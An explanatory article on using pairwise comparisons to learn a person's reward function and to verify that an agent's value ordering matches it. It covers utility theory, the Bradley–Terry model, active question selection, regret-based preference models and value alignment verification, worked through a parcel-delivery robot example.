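# Testing whether an agent's value ordering matches human preferences through pairwise comparisons

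## What does it mean for an agent's ordering to match a person's?

Pairwise comparison is a way to find out what someone values by showing them pairs of options and asking which option in each pair is better. Computer scientists use it to teach machines what people want and to test whether an existing machine ranks outcomes the way its owner does.

Few people can state their values as numbers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier group's complaint that it is hard to assign a meaningful number to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. But someone who watches two recordings of a robot clearing a table can usually say which went better. A researcher can use enough of these answers to work out the person's ranking of outcomes, then put the same questions to the robot, or to a language model, and look for disagreement.

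How much agreement counts as a match is not obvious. A robot can do what its owner would want on every ordinary day and still have a different ranking, or share the owner's whole ranking and still make choices the owner would reject.

### Preference orderings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard account, which defines strict preference and indifference in terms of weak preference. A person weakly prefers B to A when they find B at least as good as A. If they also find A at least as good as B, they are indifferent; otherwise, they strictly prefer B.

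The relation is a preference ordering when it meets two conditions. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options in the set. Transitivity means that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that violating it can lose a person money. Someone who accepts B in place of A and C in place of B, yet strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending with the same option and less money. Real choosers break these conditions. For example, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found choices by language models that no single ordering explains. Most of the theory still assumes an ordering.

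Any complete, transitive ordering of a finite set of options can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options and equal numbers to ties. One way to build such a function is to rank the options from worst to best and use each option's rank as its number. For three options without ties, this gives 1, 2, 3, but 1, 2, 900 would represent the same ordering. The function is ordinal, meaning that it represents which options are better but not how much better they are.

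Cardinal information adds how far apart the options are. In the Encyclopedia's example, a person choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ordering leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring this with a lottery. The person compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is adjusted until they like both equally. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but changing them doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps.

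Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, cannot settle which gamble to take, because that also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the 5 is changed to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first.

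### A robot, a goal and a vase

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building to a door. It can take a short route through a room, where it will knock over a vase in its path, or a long corridor around the room.

A trajectory is the record of one run: where the robot was, what it did, where that left it, and so on to the end. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. One policy can produce many trajectories, because floors are slippery and doors jam. A reward function gives each step a number, and the sum over a trajectory is its return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the return of a trajectory ξ as

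G(ξ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where s is a state, a an action, and γ a discount factor below 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The example here ignores the discount.

Much of the work on testing agents uses a simple reward function, in which features count what happens along the way and the return is the sum of those counts, each weighted by how much it matters. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, use a small island world where reaching the goal square adds 50 to the return, each step on ordinary ground subtracts 1 and each step into water subtracts 50. They point out that the features themselves can be as complicated as one likes, and can include the output of a neural network. They consider their biggest assumption to be that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share.

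The parcel robot example needs only two features, which are whether the robot reached the door and how many vases it broke. Suppose the person gives a weight of 10 to reaching the door and −4 to each broken vase. The table compares the person with two robots that give the door the same weight but penalize broken vases more heavily.

| Trajectory | Door reached | Vases broken | Person (vase −4) | Robot (vase −12) | Robot (vase −9) |
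|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: takes the corridor | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: takes the short way | 1 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| C: stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: breaks the vase, never arrives | 0 | 1 | −4 | −12 | −9 |

Saying that a robot "prefers" A to B means that A has the higher return under its reward function. It implies nothing about what goes on inside the machine.

Two reward functions can assign different numbers and still produce the same ordering. Multiplying every weight by ten, for example, changes no ranking. A designer could also add reward when the robot enters the corridor and subtract the same amount when it leaves, so that the two changes cancel over a whole run. Skalse and colleagues study a general family of such changes, called potential shaping, which can alter the reward at many steps without changing the order of complete trajectories. Finding that two reward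 functions differ is therefore no evidence of misalignment.

### Three standards of match

One standard concerns only the agent's best behaviour. Brown and colleagues count a robot as exactly aligned with a person when every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function is also optimal under the person's. It is not enough for the person's favourite policy to be optimal for the robot. If the robot's reward weights are all zero, every policy is optimal for it, including ones that break vases, so it might choose one of those. But it does no harm if the robot prefers one of two routes that the person finds equally good.

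A different standard requires the agent and the person to rank every trajectory the same way. In a world without chance, this standard is stricter, as the robot with vase weight −12 shows. The person ranks A over B over C, while the robot ranks A over C over B. Both rank the corridor first, so the robot does what its owner wants as long as the corridor is open. If a trolley blocks the corridor, the person would want the parcel delivered even though the vase would break, for a return of 6, but the robot stands still, for a return of 0. The failure would be more troubling if the two sets of weights were swapped, because the robot would then smash a vase that its owner would have given up the delivery to save.

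Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a textbook grid world that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is defined as reaching the goal as fast as possible, the definition doesn't distinguish a robot that loiters at the start from one that walks into the fire, because both are simply suboptimal.

How much the two standards differ depends on what the tester counts as part of the environment. Brown and colleagues require good behaviour from every state, including states that a well-behaved robot would seldom visit. If "standing at the start with the corridor blocked" is one of those states, the robot with vase weight −12 fails their standard too. It passes only if the tester's model of the building has no trolley in it.

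An agent that ranks every trajectory as a person does can still disagree with that person when outcomes depend on chance. The robot with vase weight −9 ranks all four trajectories exactly as the person does. Suppose the corridor has a door that jams half the time and leaves the robot stuck inside, with the parcel undelivered and the vase intact. Trying the corridor is then an even gamble between A and C. The person values that gamble at 5 and the short way, B, at 6, so the person would rather the robot break the vase. The robot also values the gamble at 5 but values the short way at only 1, so it tries the door. They disagree because B is six tenths of the way from C to A on the person's scale but only one tenth of the way on the robot's.

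Skalse and colleagues prove that most of the usual sources of data about a reward function, in unlimited supply, contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for the given environment. They show that error-free comparisons of trajectories are an exception, because these give only the order of the trajectories, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain.

The same gap turns up in work on language models. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. One model may do better on some prompts and worse on others, so which is better overall depends on the size of each difference. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) suggests that a small amount of cardinal data could help, such as a flag on especially bad answers or a note of how strong a preference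 is. It draws on a voting result that, without cardinal questions, the worst-case ratio of the best option's value to the chosen option's value grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. To keep that ratio below a constant, the number of cardinal questions needs to grow no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of options.

The third standard gives up on perfection and sets a tolerance, which writers in the field call ε (epsilon). An agent's regret is how far its behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour, by the person's values. For Brown and colleagues a policy π is ε-aligned when

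V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V^π(s) is the expected return of the policy from state s under the person's reward function and V\*(s) is the best expected return anyone could get from there. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. When the robot with vase weight −9 tries the jamming door, it gets 5 where 6 was possible. Its regret there is 1, and a tester who sets ε at 1 would let that pass. The robot that stands still in front of the trolley has a regret of 6.

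A tolerance ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the person's weights. An ε of 1 is worth a quarter of a vase here, but it would be worth a fortieth if the person had written their weights as 100 and −40. Someone who knows only the person's order therefore can't set ε.

An ordinary reward function can express some preferences only if every policy within a set tolerance of the best counts as acceptable. Abel and colleagues describe an agent that picks one of two actions in each of two states, where three of the four possible policies are acceptable and the fourth is not. For example, there might be a vase in each of two rooms, and a person who accepts one broken vase but not two. If breaking either vase alone carries no penalty, breaking both carries none, so any step-by-step reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the fourth just as good. With a penalty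 of 1 for each broken vase, the returns are 0, −1, −1 and −2, so the three acceptable policies are within 1 of the best and the unacceptable one is not.

### What one comparison rules out

Suppose the person answers without error and picks A over B, the corridor over the short way. Both trajectories reach the door, so that feature cancels, and what remains is that the vase weight must be negative. Now they pick B over C. That means 10 − 4 > 0 in the example or, for someone who does not know the numbers, that the door weight plus the vase weight is greater than zero. Brown and colleagues write the general rule as

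w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)) > 0,

where w is the list of weights and Φ the list of feature counts along a trajectory.

The possible values can be plotted on a plane, with the door weight along one axis and the vase weight along the other, so that each point is one set of values. Each comparison corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and the answer rules out everything on one side of it. The remaining side is a half-space, and the inequality that defines it is a half-space constraint. The person's first answer removes half the plane, and the second leaves only a 45-degree wedge, an eighth of the whole. The weights (10, −4) and (10, −9) lie inside the wedge, while (10, −12) falls outside. Brown and colleagues base their test of agents on a region formed in this way, called the aligned reward polytope.

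Every line passes through the origin, so the points (10, −4) and (100, −40) always fall on the same side, and error-free comparisons never fix the overall scale. A comparison also gives no information about a feature on which the two trajectories do not differ. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the weights concern the rug, dirt and the goal. With three weights, the line becomes a plane. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal, only one of which crosses the rug, removes the half of the space in which walking on the rug is good but leaves the weight of the goal as uncertain as before.

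Real people make mistakes, and they make more of them when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model puts this into a formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

The probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the gap between their values and on β, which measures how reliable the chooser is. With β set to 1 ("unit scale"), both options are equally likely to be chosen when the gap is 0. The chance of choosing the better option is 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2, and about 95% for a gap of 3. When β is 0, the chooser picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the formula approaches the half-space constraint. Jeon and colleagues derive this rule by assuming a chooser who gets within some margin of the best option on average and is otherwise as random as possible.

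Under this model, an answer shifts the odds between sets of weights but doesn't rule any of them out. For example, a person with β = 0.25 has an 82% chance of picking the short way over staying put if their vase weight is −4, and a 38% chance if it is −12. Picking the short way once therefore favours −4 over −12 by about 2.2 to 1, and five independent answers of the same kind would favour it by nearly 50 to 1.

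Errors in choices can reveal how far apart the options are in value, as well as their order. The same person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 82% of the time, and running the formula backwards turns those frequencies into gaps in the ratio 4 to 6. That places B six tenths of the way from C to A, the same figure a lottery would have produced. A person who never made errors would pick A over B and B over C every time, and those choices would show only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more precisely than perfect ones do, but the result assumes unlimited data and errors of exactly this form. Many other patterns of error would not reveal the distances. Human errors are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, so distances inferred from choice frequencies are less trustworthy than the order.

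### Learning, training and checking

Researchers use comparisons in three ways. The first is to learn a person's values. The person answers the questions, and the researcher estimates how much weight the person gives each value, without needing to train or test a machine.

Training an agent goes further and changes how a machine behaves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common method for language models. Developers build a reward model by adding a small output layer that produces a single number to a language model, then fitting it to pairs of answers in which a person chose one and rejected the other. The training penalty for each pair is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the chosen answer, r₂ is that of the rejected one, and σ is the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer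 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Developers then train a second model to produce answers that score well.

In checking, an already trained agent answers the questions, and the tester passes or fails it by comparing its answers with the person's. Brown and colleagues call this value alignment verification and liken it to a driving test, a short, fixed set of questions for any candidate. If the person cannot write their values down, the tester must first learn them from the person's own comparisons, so checking often includes a round of learning.

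Checking a robot's ranking can still take fewer questions than learning the values behind the table. Learning the values requires telling a vase weight of −4 from one of −9. Checking whether a robot with these two features ranks the four trajectories correctly takes only two questions, A against B and B against C, because all the weights consistent with both answers produce the same ranking. Two questions are no longer enough if the building has a door that jams.

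## How is a person's ordering recovered from their choices?

To recover a person's ordering, a researcher can start with a list of guesses, each a full set of weights, and treat them all as equally likely. The researcher shows the person two trajectories, notes which one they pick, and shifts probability towards the guesses under which that pick was likely. The researcher then repeats this with new pairs. After enough answers, most of the probability is on a few similar guesses.

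Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the reweighting step as

P(w | Q, q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) × P(w),

where w is a candidate set of weights, Q is the pair on show and q is the person's pick. P(w) is the candidate's probability before the answer. P(q | Q, w) is the chance that someone with those weights would make that pick, and it comes from a model of human choice such as Bradley–Terry. The sign ∝ means that the researcher rescales the results afterwards so that they add up to 1.

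In the parcel robot example, suppose the door weight is known to be 10 and there are four candidates for the vase weight. The owner's true vase weight is −4, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 0.25. The owner first chooses between the short way, which breaks one vase, and staying put, then between a route that breaks two vases and staying put. They pick the delivery both times.

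| Candidate vase weight | Probability at the start | Chance of picking the short way | Probability after answer 1 | Chance of picking the two-vase route | Probability after answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 25% | 82% | 41% | 62% | 86% |
| −9 | 25% | 56% | 28% | 12% | 11% |
| −12 | 25% | 38% | 19% | 3% | 2% |
| −15 | 25% | 22% | 11% | 1% | under 1% |

A mistaken answer from the owner doesn't permanently rule out a candidate, because later answers can restore it. Because real weights vary continuously, Bıyık and colleagues use a random sample of candidates instead of a complete list.

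### Choosing the next question

Some questions would teach the researcher nothing if the owner never made errors. For example, all four candidates rank the corridor above the short way, so the owner's answer to that comparison would already be known. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually pick whichever single question looks best given the answers so far, then repeat.

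*Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh et al., 2017) popularized one rule for this, volume removal, which picks the pair whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the candidates. If the owner never errs, each answer eliminates every candidate that predicted the opposite. When the owner chooses between the short way and staying put, two of the four candidates predict each answer, so either answer eliminates half of them. Only the −4 candidate predicts that the owner will pick the two-vase route over staying put. That question has a one-in-four chance of eliminating three quarters of the candidates and a three-in-four chance of eliminating one quarter, so it eliminates only 0.375 of them on average.

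Bıyık and colleagues proposed maximising information gain instead, measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The two-and-two split always cuts four candidates to two, so it gives exactly 1 bit. The one-and-three split leaves one candidate a quarter of the time, which gives 2 bits, and three candidates the rest of the time, which gives about 0.42 bits, for an average of 0.81 bits. So if the owner never errs, the two rules agree that the even split is the better question.

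They come apart once the owner makes mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues show that the information gain equals

H(q | Q) − average over w of H(q | Q, w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the researcher is about which option the owner will pick. The second is how unsure the researcher would still be after learning the owner's weights, because the owner chooses partly at random. A good question has a large first term and a small second one: the researcher can't predict the answer, but the owner can give it with confidence.

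Volume removal has no second term, so its score depends only on the average chance of each answer across the candidates. That average is fifty-fifty when half the candidates imply a sure pick of the left-hand option and half a sure pick of the right-hand one, but also when every candidate implies a coin flip. The next table gives both scores for the parcel robot.

| Question | Share removed, no errors | Bits, no errors | Share removed, β = 0.25 | Bits, β = 0.25 |
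|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way or staying put | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Two-vase route or staying put | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Two copies of the same recording | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the error-prone owner, volume removal still selects the question comparing the short way with staying put, but information gain now selects the lopsided two-vase question. An owner with a vase weight of −9 or −12 would value the short way and staying put almost equally, with gaps of 1 and 2, and would often pick the one they value less. On the two-vase question, the gap is at least 8 for three of the four candidate weights.

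The bottom row of the table shows a flaw in volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest score, although nobody can learn anything from comparing them. They argue that the rule works in practice because search algorithms tend to settle on a fairly good pair before they find an identical one. Even then, the pair can be nearly useless because the two options are too similar. In their example, a household robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and volume removal halves that range by having the person choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

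The group also tested the two rules on people, 15 in simulations of driving and of tossing an object into baskets, and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in shuffled order, half chosen by each rule. On every task people rated the information-gain questions as easier, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Participants had first ranked the features in plain language to keep their answers consistent, so people who answer without doing this may do worse. The information-gain rule also depends on the choice model, because the model determines which questions count as easy.

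Researchers can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. They set a minimum expected gain for each question and stop when no remaining question meets its minimum. Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated raters answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that information gain rewards precision about weights even when it doesn't matter. In a building with one vase, weights of −12 and −15 rank all the trajectories the same way, yet a question that separates them still counts as informative. Ellis and colleagues instead score a question by how closely the remaining candidates would agree on something the designer cares about, such as the ranking of trajectories in the place where the robot will work. They report improvements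 of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that carry over to a new setting. The designer does have to know what will matter in that setting. For example, weights of −4 and −9 also rank the four trajectories alike, but they lead to different choices if the corridor has a door that jams.

### From listed weights to video clips

Candidate weights are useful only if someone has already named the features. Paul Christiano and colleagues removed that requirement in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a neural network to give each step a reward, so that the clips people picked tended to have the higher total. The agent then learned from those rewards, and people compared clips of its new behaviour. Instead of a list of candidates, they used several separately trained networks, and they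 showed raters the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. A simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour, according to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Developers later used the same procedure on language models.

Kompatscher and colleagues designed an interface to collect more feedback in each minute of a rater's time. It arranges the clips in a ring, with similar behaviours close together, and lets the rater judge one group of clips against another. The software turns each judgement into as many pairwise preferences as there are clips in the larger group. Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with this interface and 21 minutes with the ordinary one, to teach the one-legged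 robot to move to the right.

The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, but that figure counts pairs that the software derived from the group judgements, so the raters did not make 86.7% more decisions. Robots trained through the group interface scored 1,043 on average against 648, but with ten people the difference was not statistically significant. The larger improvement the paper claims, 69%, comes from simulated raters. The simulated user of the group interface chose groups by their true average reward, which a real user can only judge by eye.

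The error rates in this study may be more useful to someone planning to elicit values. Kompatscher and colleagues told the raters to judge movement to the right first and to use height as the tie-breaker, so every question had a correct answer that didn't depend on the raters' own values. The experts still got 12.8% of the ordinary pairs wrong, and 10.8% of the pairs from group judgements.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), a robot study, used a simpler set-up. Ten people from outside the author team each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two simulated tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. They saw the two videos side by side and couldn't declare a tie, so they had to choose one even if they saw no difference. The researchers trained a separate robot on each person's 50 answers. With one version of their method, these robots opened the door in 86% of attempts and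 pressed the button in 56%, compared with 74% and 45% for robots that imitated recorded behaviour.

Most of the experiments in *PAWS* used no human raters. A well-trained robot policy supplied the answers for fourteen tasks. Simulated answers are common in this field because human comparisons are expensive, and they are a fair way to compare learning methods. But they follow whatever choice rule the researchers programmed, so they can't show whether people follow that rule.

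### What unlimited answers would settle

Some parts of a person's reward function can't be recovered from any number of comparisons. Skalse and colleagues work out which parts these are when the person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β. If the person compares every possible pair of trajectory fragments, the answers determine the reward of every step except those that can't occur, such as walking through a wall. If the person compares only complete trajectories from the starting point, the answers also can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by potential shaping, or determine the reward of anything the robot can never reach.

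Comparisons made without errors reveal much less about the rewards than comparisons made with errors. In some environments, error-free comparisons stay the same under any change to the rewards that keeps single steps in the same order and maps zero to zero.

The errors help because the Bradley–Terry formula can be inverted to calculate the gaps in value between options from how often the person makes errors. If β is unknown, the researcher can recover the gaps only up to a common scale factor.

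But the calculation is reliable only if the formula correctly describes how people make mistakes. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot picks the wrong option on one question in ten, however far apart the options are. They will pick the corridor over the short way 90% of the time, and the short way over staying put 90% of the time. A researcher who trusts the formula will conclude that the two gaps are equal and place the short way halfway between the other two, when it belongs six tenths of the way from staying put to the corridor. If the corridor door jams half the time, the owner wants the robot to take the short way, but the researcher's estimate implies a tie. Collecting more answers will make the researcher more certain of the wrong number without correcting it.

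A third comparison would expose this mistake. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time should pick A over C almost 99% of the time, but the owner who slips at random will do so only 90% of the time. This check would miss other departures from the model. If an owner's sense of value flattens out towards the top of the scale, their choices can fit the formula perfectly while the distances recovered from them are wrong.

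The lottery method of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern also works on trajectories. It measures how far apart they are in value without assuming anything about how people err. It assumes instead that people weigh gambles by expected value, and its questions are harder to answer.

The lengths of the clips matter too. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length, because both totals change equally. It can still reverse what an agent does. If each step on the way to a goal has a reward of -1, the best policy is to get there quickly, but adding 2 to every step's reward makes it best never to arrive. This is consistent with the result of Skalse and colleagues, who allow comparisons between fragments of different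 lengths, including an empty one, but experiments usually show clips of equal length. When Knox and colleagues tested tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, learning from clip totals performed very badly unless they added a special fix.

Taranovic and colleagues emphasise a further problem when the number of answers is limited. An answer about a clip constrains the sum of the step values over the whole clip, and many different sets of step values have the same sum. A robot that learns from the value of each step therefore relies on values that the answers haven't determined. In the paper's simulations with 500 comparisons, robots that learned from whole-clip values succeeded on 78% of attempts, and robots that learned from single-step values succeeded on between 63% and 67%.

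### Do people judge total reward or regret?

The standard formula assumes that someone comparing two clips cares about the total reward collected within each one. Knox and colleagues think this is wrong. They propose that people judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best it could have done, which is the regret of the clip. Where chance plays no part, the definition is

regret = V\*(start) − [reward in the clip + V\*(end)],

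where V\* is the best return available from a given state onwards. The end state counts because a clip can stop just before the consequences arrive.

Their example is a pair of clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and ends up heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash at the start, and the driver escapes with a scrape. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that a scrape carries a penalty of 5 and a crash a penalty of 100, and that a scrape was the best possible outcome in the second clip.

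| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from the start | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Total reward favours the first clip and regret favours the second, which most people would presumably choose. A learner that assumes people choose by total reward would then wrongly infer that scraping against walls is good, because the scrape is the only recorded difference between the clips and the person preferred the clip that contained it.

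Knox and colleagues tested which account fits real choices by recruiting people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips of a delivery agent on a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the agent's reward, running into a sheep subtracted 50, and each step subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned under the regret model led to better behaviour. The evidence comes from one small world in which everything relevant was visible. The regret model also depends on people recognising good play when they see it, and Knox and colleagues accept that raters with little expertise are less able to do this.

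The delivery task also involved no luck, which is where the total-reward and regret accounts differ most. Judged by total reward, a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning is excellent. Under the full version of regret, which compares the expected value of the action taken with that of the best action, buying the ticket was a mistake even though it won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that the instructions or the interface may influence which they use. If so, the wording of the question can affect the measured ordering.

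If people judge by regret, their answers are more informative than if they judge by total reward. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. A person who judges by total reward and never errs will rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then be worse than the safe option on average. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble, whether it wins or loses, when the prize is 11, and the safe option when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based comparisons always identifies the optimal policies, with or without errors.

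*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner treats their answers as judgements of total reward. The learner then fits each step's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. Advantage depends on what else the agent could have done. Taking the short way past the vase has a regret of 4 when the corridor is open and 0 when it is blocked, though the vase is worth the same in both cases. Numbers learned in one building may therefore be wrong in another.

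Researchers haven't settled on one response. Taranovic and colleagues adopt the regret account, but their simulated raters also judge by advantage, so good results with those raters aren't independent evidence for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the total-reward formula but ask about whole trajectories instead of short clips, to reduce the harm from a wrong model of choice. When two trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the difference in their regret equals the difference in their total reward, so the two accounts predict the same choices. The drawback is that whole trajectories can be long, and Taranovic and colleagues cut their recordings into short segments because they consider reliable human judgements of long ones hard to obtain.

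## How can a few comparisons certify an agent?

A person who has an ordering, whether written down or estimated from their choices, can use it to judge an agent someone else trained. The direct way is to put the agent in every possible situation and check what it does. Karnan (2024) points out in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* that this is expensive and often impossible, because a task such as driving has too many situations. He judged his own navigation robots on sample runs instead. He measured how far a robot strayed from a route a human had demonstrated, counted the runs that reached the goal while respecting an operator's ranking of terrains, and gave participants questionnaires about how safely and considerately a robot moved around people. These checks don't guarantee how the robot will behave in runs outside the sample.

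Brown and colleagues wanted a guarantee from as few questions as possible, and they got that guarantee under some strong assumptions about the agent. For their island world, the test consists of two comparisons.

### Two kinds of mistake

A test can pass an agent that is misaligned, or fail one that is aligned. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions T that keeps both mistakes within limits chosen by the tester:

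minimise the number of questions in T, subject to

P(agent passes T | agent is not ε-aligned) ≤ δ₁

P(agent fails T | agent is ε-aligned) ≤ δ₂

The conditions must hold for every agent that might take the test. The tolerance ε is the most regret the tester will accept, δ₁ is the limit on false passes, and δ₂ is the limit on false failures. With only one limit the problem would be trivial, because the tester could avoid false failures by passing every agent, or avoid false passes by failing every agent, without asking any questions.

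How low δ₁ should be depends on how many of the candidates are misaligned. Suppose only one agent in a hundred is aligned, and the test always passes that one but also passes 5% of the others. About six of the hundred will pass, and about five of those will be misaligned.

The cleanest results are for exact alignment, where ε is 0 and the test never passes a misaligned agent. Brown and colleagues first assume that the person can write down their weights, that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and that the agent is rational, meaning it always takes an action with the highest expected return under its own reward function.

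### The aligned reward polytope

The tester has to establish both that the person's best policy is optimal for the agent and that the agent rates whatever the person would reject as worse. The first condition isn't enough, since an agent whose weights are all zero meets it. So does a parcel robot with a door weight of 10 and a vase weight of 0. It rates the corridor, which its owner wants it to take, the same as the short way, where it would break the vase.

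This gives one inequality for each bad action in each state. Let a be an action that the person counts as best in state s, and b an action that they don't. Let Φ(s, a) be the feature counts to expect if the agent takes a and then follows the person's best policy for the rest of the run, and define Φ(s, b) the same way. The agent's weights w′ must satisfy

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0.

For the parcel robot, let d be the weight on reaching the door and v the weight on a broken vase. When the corridor is open, the owner's first choice is for the robot to take it. This beats the short way if −v > 0 and beats staying put if d > 0. When a trolley blocks the corridor, the owner's first choice is the short way, which beats staying put if d + v > 0. If the robot has already broken the vase, going on to the door has to beat giving up, which again requires d > 0.

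The region where all the inequalities hold is called the aligned reward polytope. In this example, it is the 45-degree wedge where breaking a vase is bad but not bad enough to outweigh a delivery. If the tester's model of the building has no trolley, the third inequality disappears and the region grows to a quarter of the plane. A robot with a vase weight of −12 is therefore aligned in the model without the trolley but misaligned in the model with it.

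The test excludes the troublesome cases because its inequalities are strict. If all the weights are zero, the left-hand side is 0 rather than greater than 0, so the agent fails. The robot with a vase weight of 0 also fails because it lies exactly on the boundary of the wedge.

The reason weights inside the polytope guarantee alignment is easiest to see when the person has exactly one best action in every state. Each inequality then means that if the agent departs from the person's policy for one step and then returns to it, the agent's return, measured by its own weights, goes down. If a plan departs from the policy several times, it follows the policy after the last departure, so undoing that departure raises the return. The departure before it is now the last one, and undoing that raises the return again. Continuing backwards removes every departure and raises the return at each step. The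 argument extends to endless runs because discounting makes departures in the distant future matter as little as one likes. Since every departure lowers the return, the person's policy is the only best one for the agent, and a rational agent will follow it.

In this simple case, the polytope also contains the weights of every agent whose only optimal policy is the person's. Any single-step departure from that policy must lower such an agent's return, so its weights satisfy all the inequalities.

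Every agent inside the polytope is aligned, but when the owner is indifferent between some options, an agent outside it may or may not be. Suppose the corridor splits into a carpeted branch and a tiled branch, and the owner doesn't mind which one the robot takes. To be safe, the tester requires the robot to prefer the corridor to the short way whichever branch it takes afterwards. A robot that doesn't mind tiles but dislikes carpet more than breaking a vase will always take the tiled branch, so it will never break the vase or do anything else the owner objects to. But it ranks the carpeted branch below the short way, which violates one of the inequalities, so it falls outside the polytope even though it is aligned.

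### Turning inequalities into questions

How the tester checks the inequalities depends on what the agent can reveal. If the tester can read the agent's weights, they can put them straight into the inequalities without asking further questions. If the agent will only report its reward for particular states, the tester needs about as many well-chosen states as there are features, and can then solve the resulting equations for the weights. If the agent reports only the long-run value of states and actions, the tester can recover the reward for a step by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action.

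Comparing trajectories requires less of the agent, which only has to rank two recordings rather than produce numbers. In a deterministic world, taking an action and then following the person's best policy leads to exactly one trajectory. The tester can therefore show the agent the trajectory that begins with action a and the one that begins with action b. If the agent ranks the first higher, its weights satisfy the corresponding inequality.

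This is harder when outcomes depend on chance, because Φ is then an average over many possible runs, and a single recording doesn't show that average. The tester can instead use other pairs of trajectories, as long as their inequalities together rule out all weights outside the polytope.

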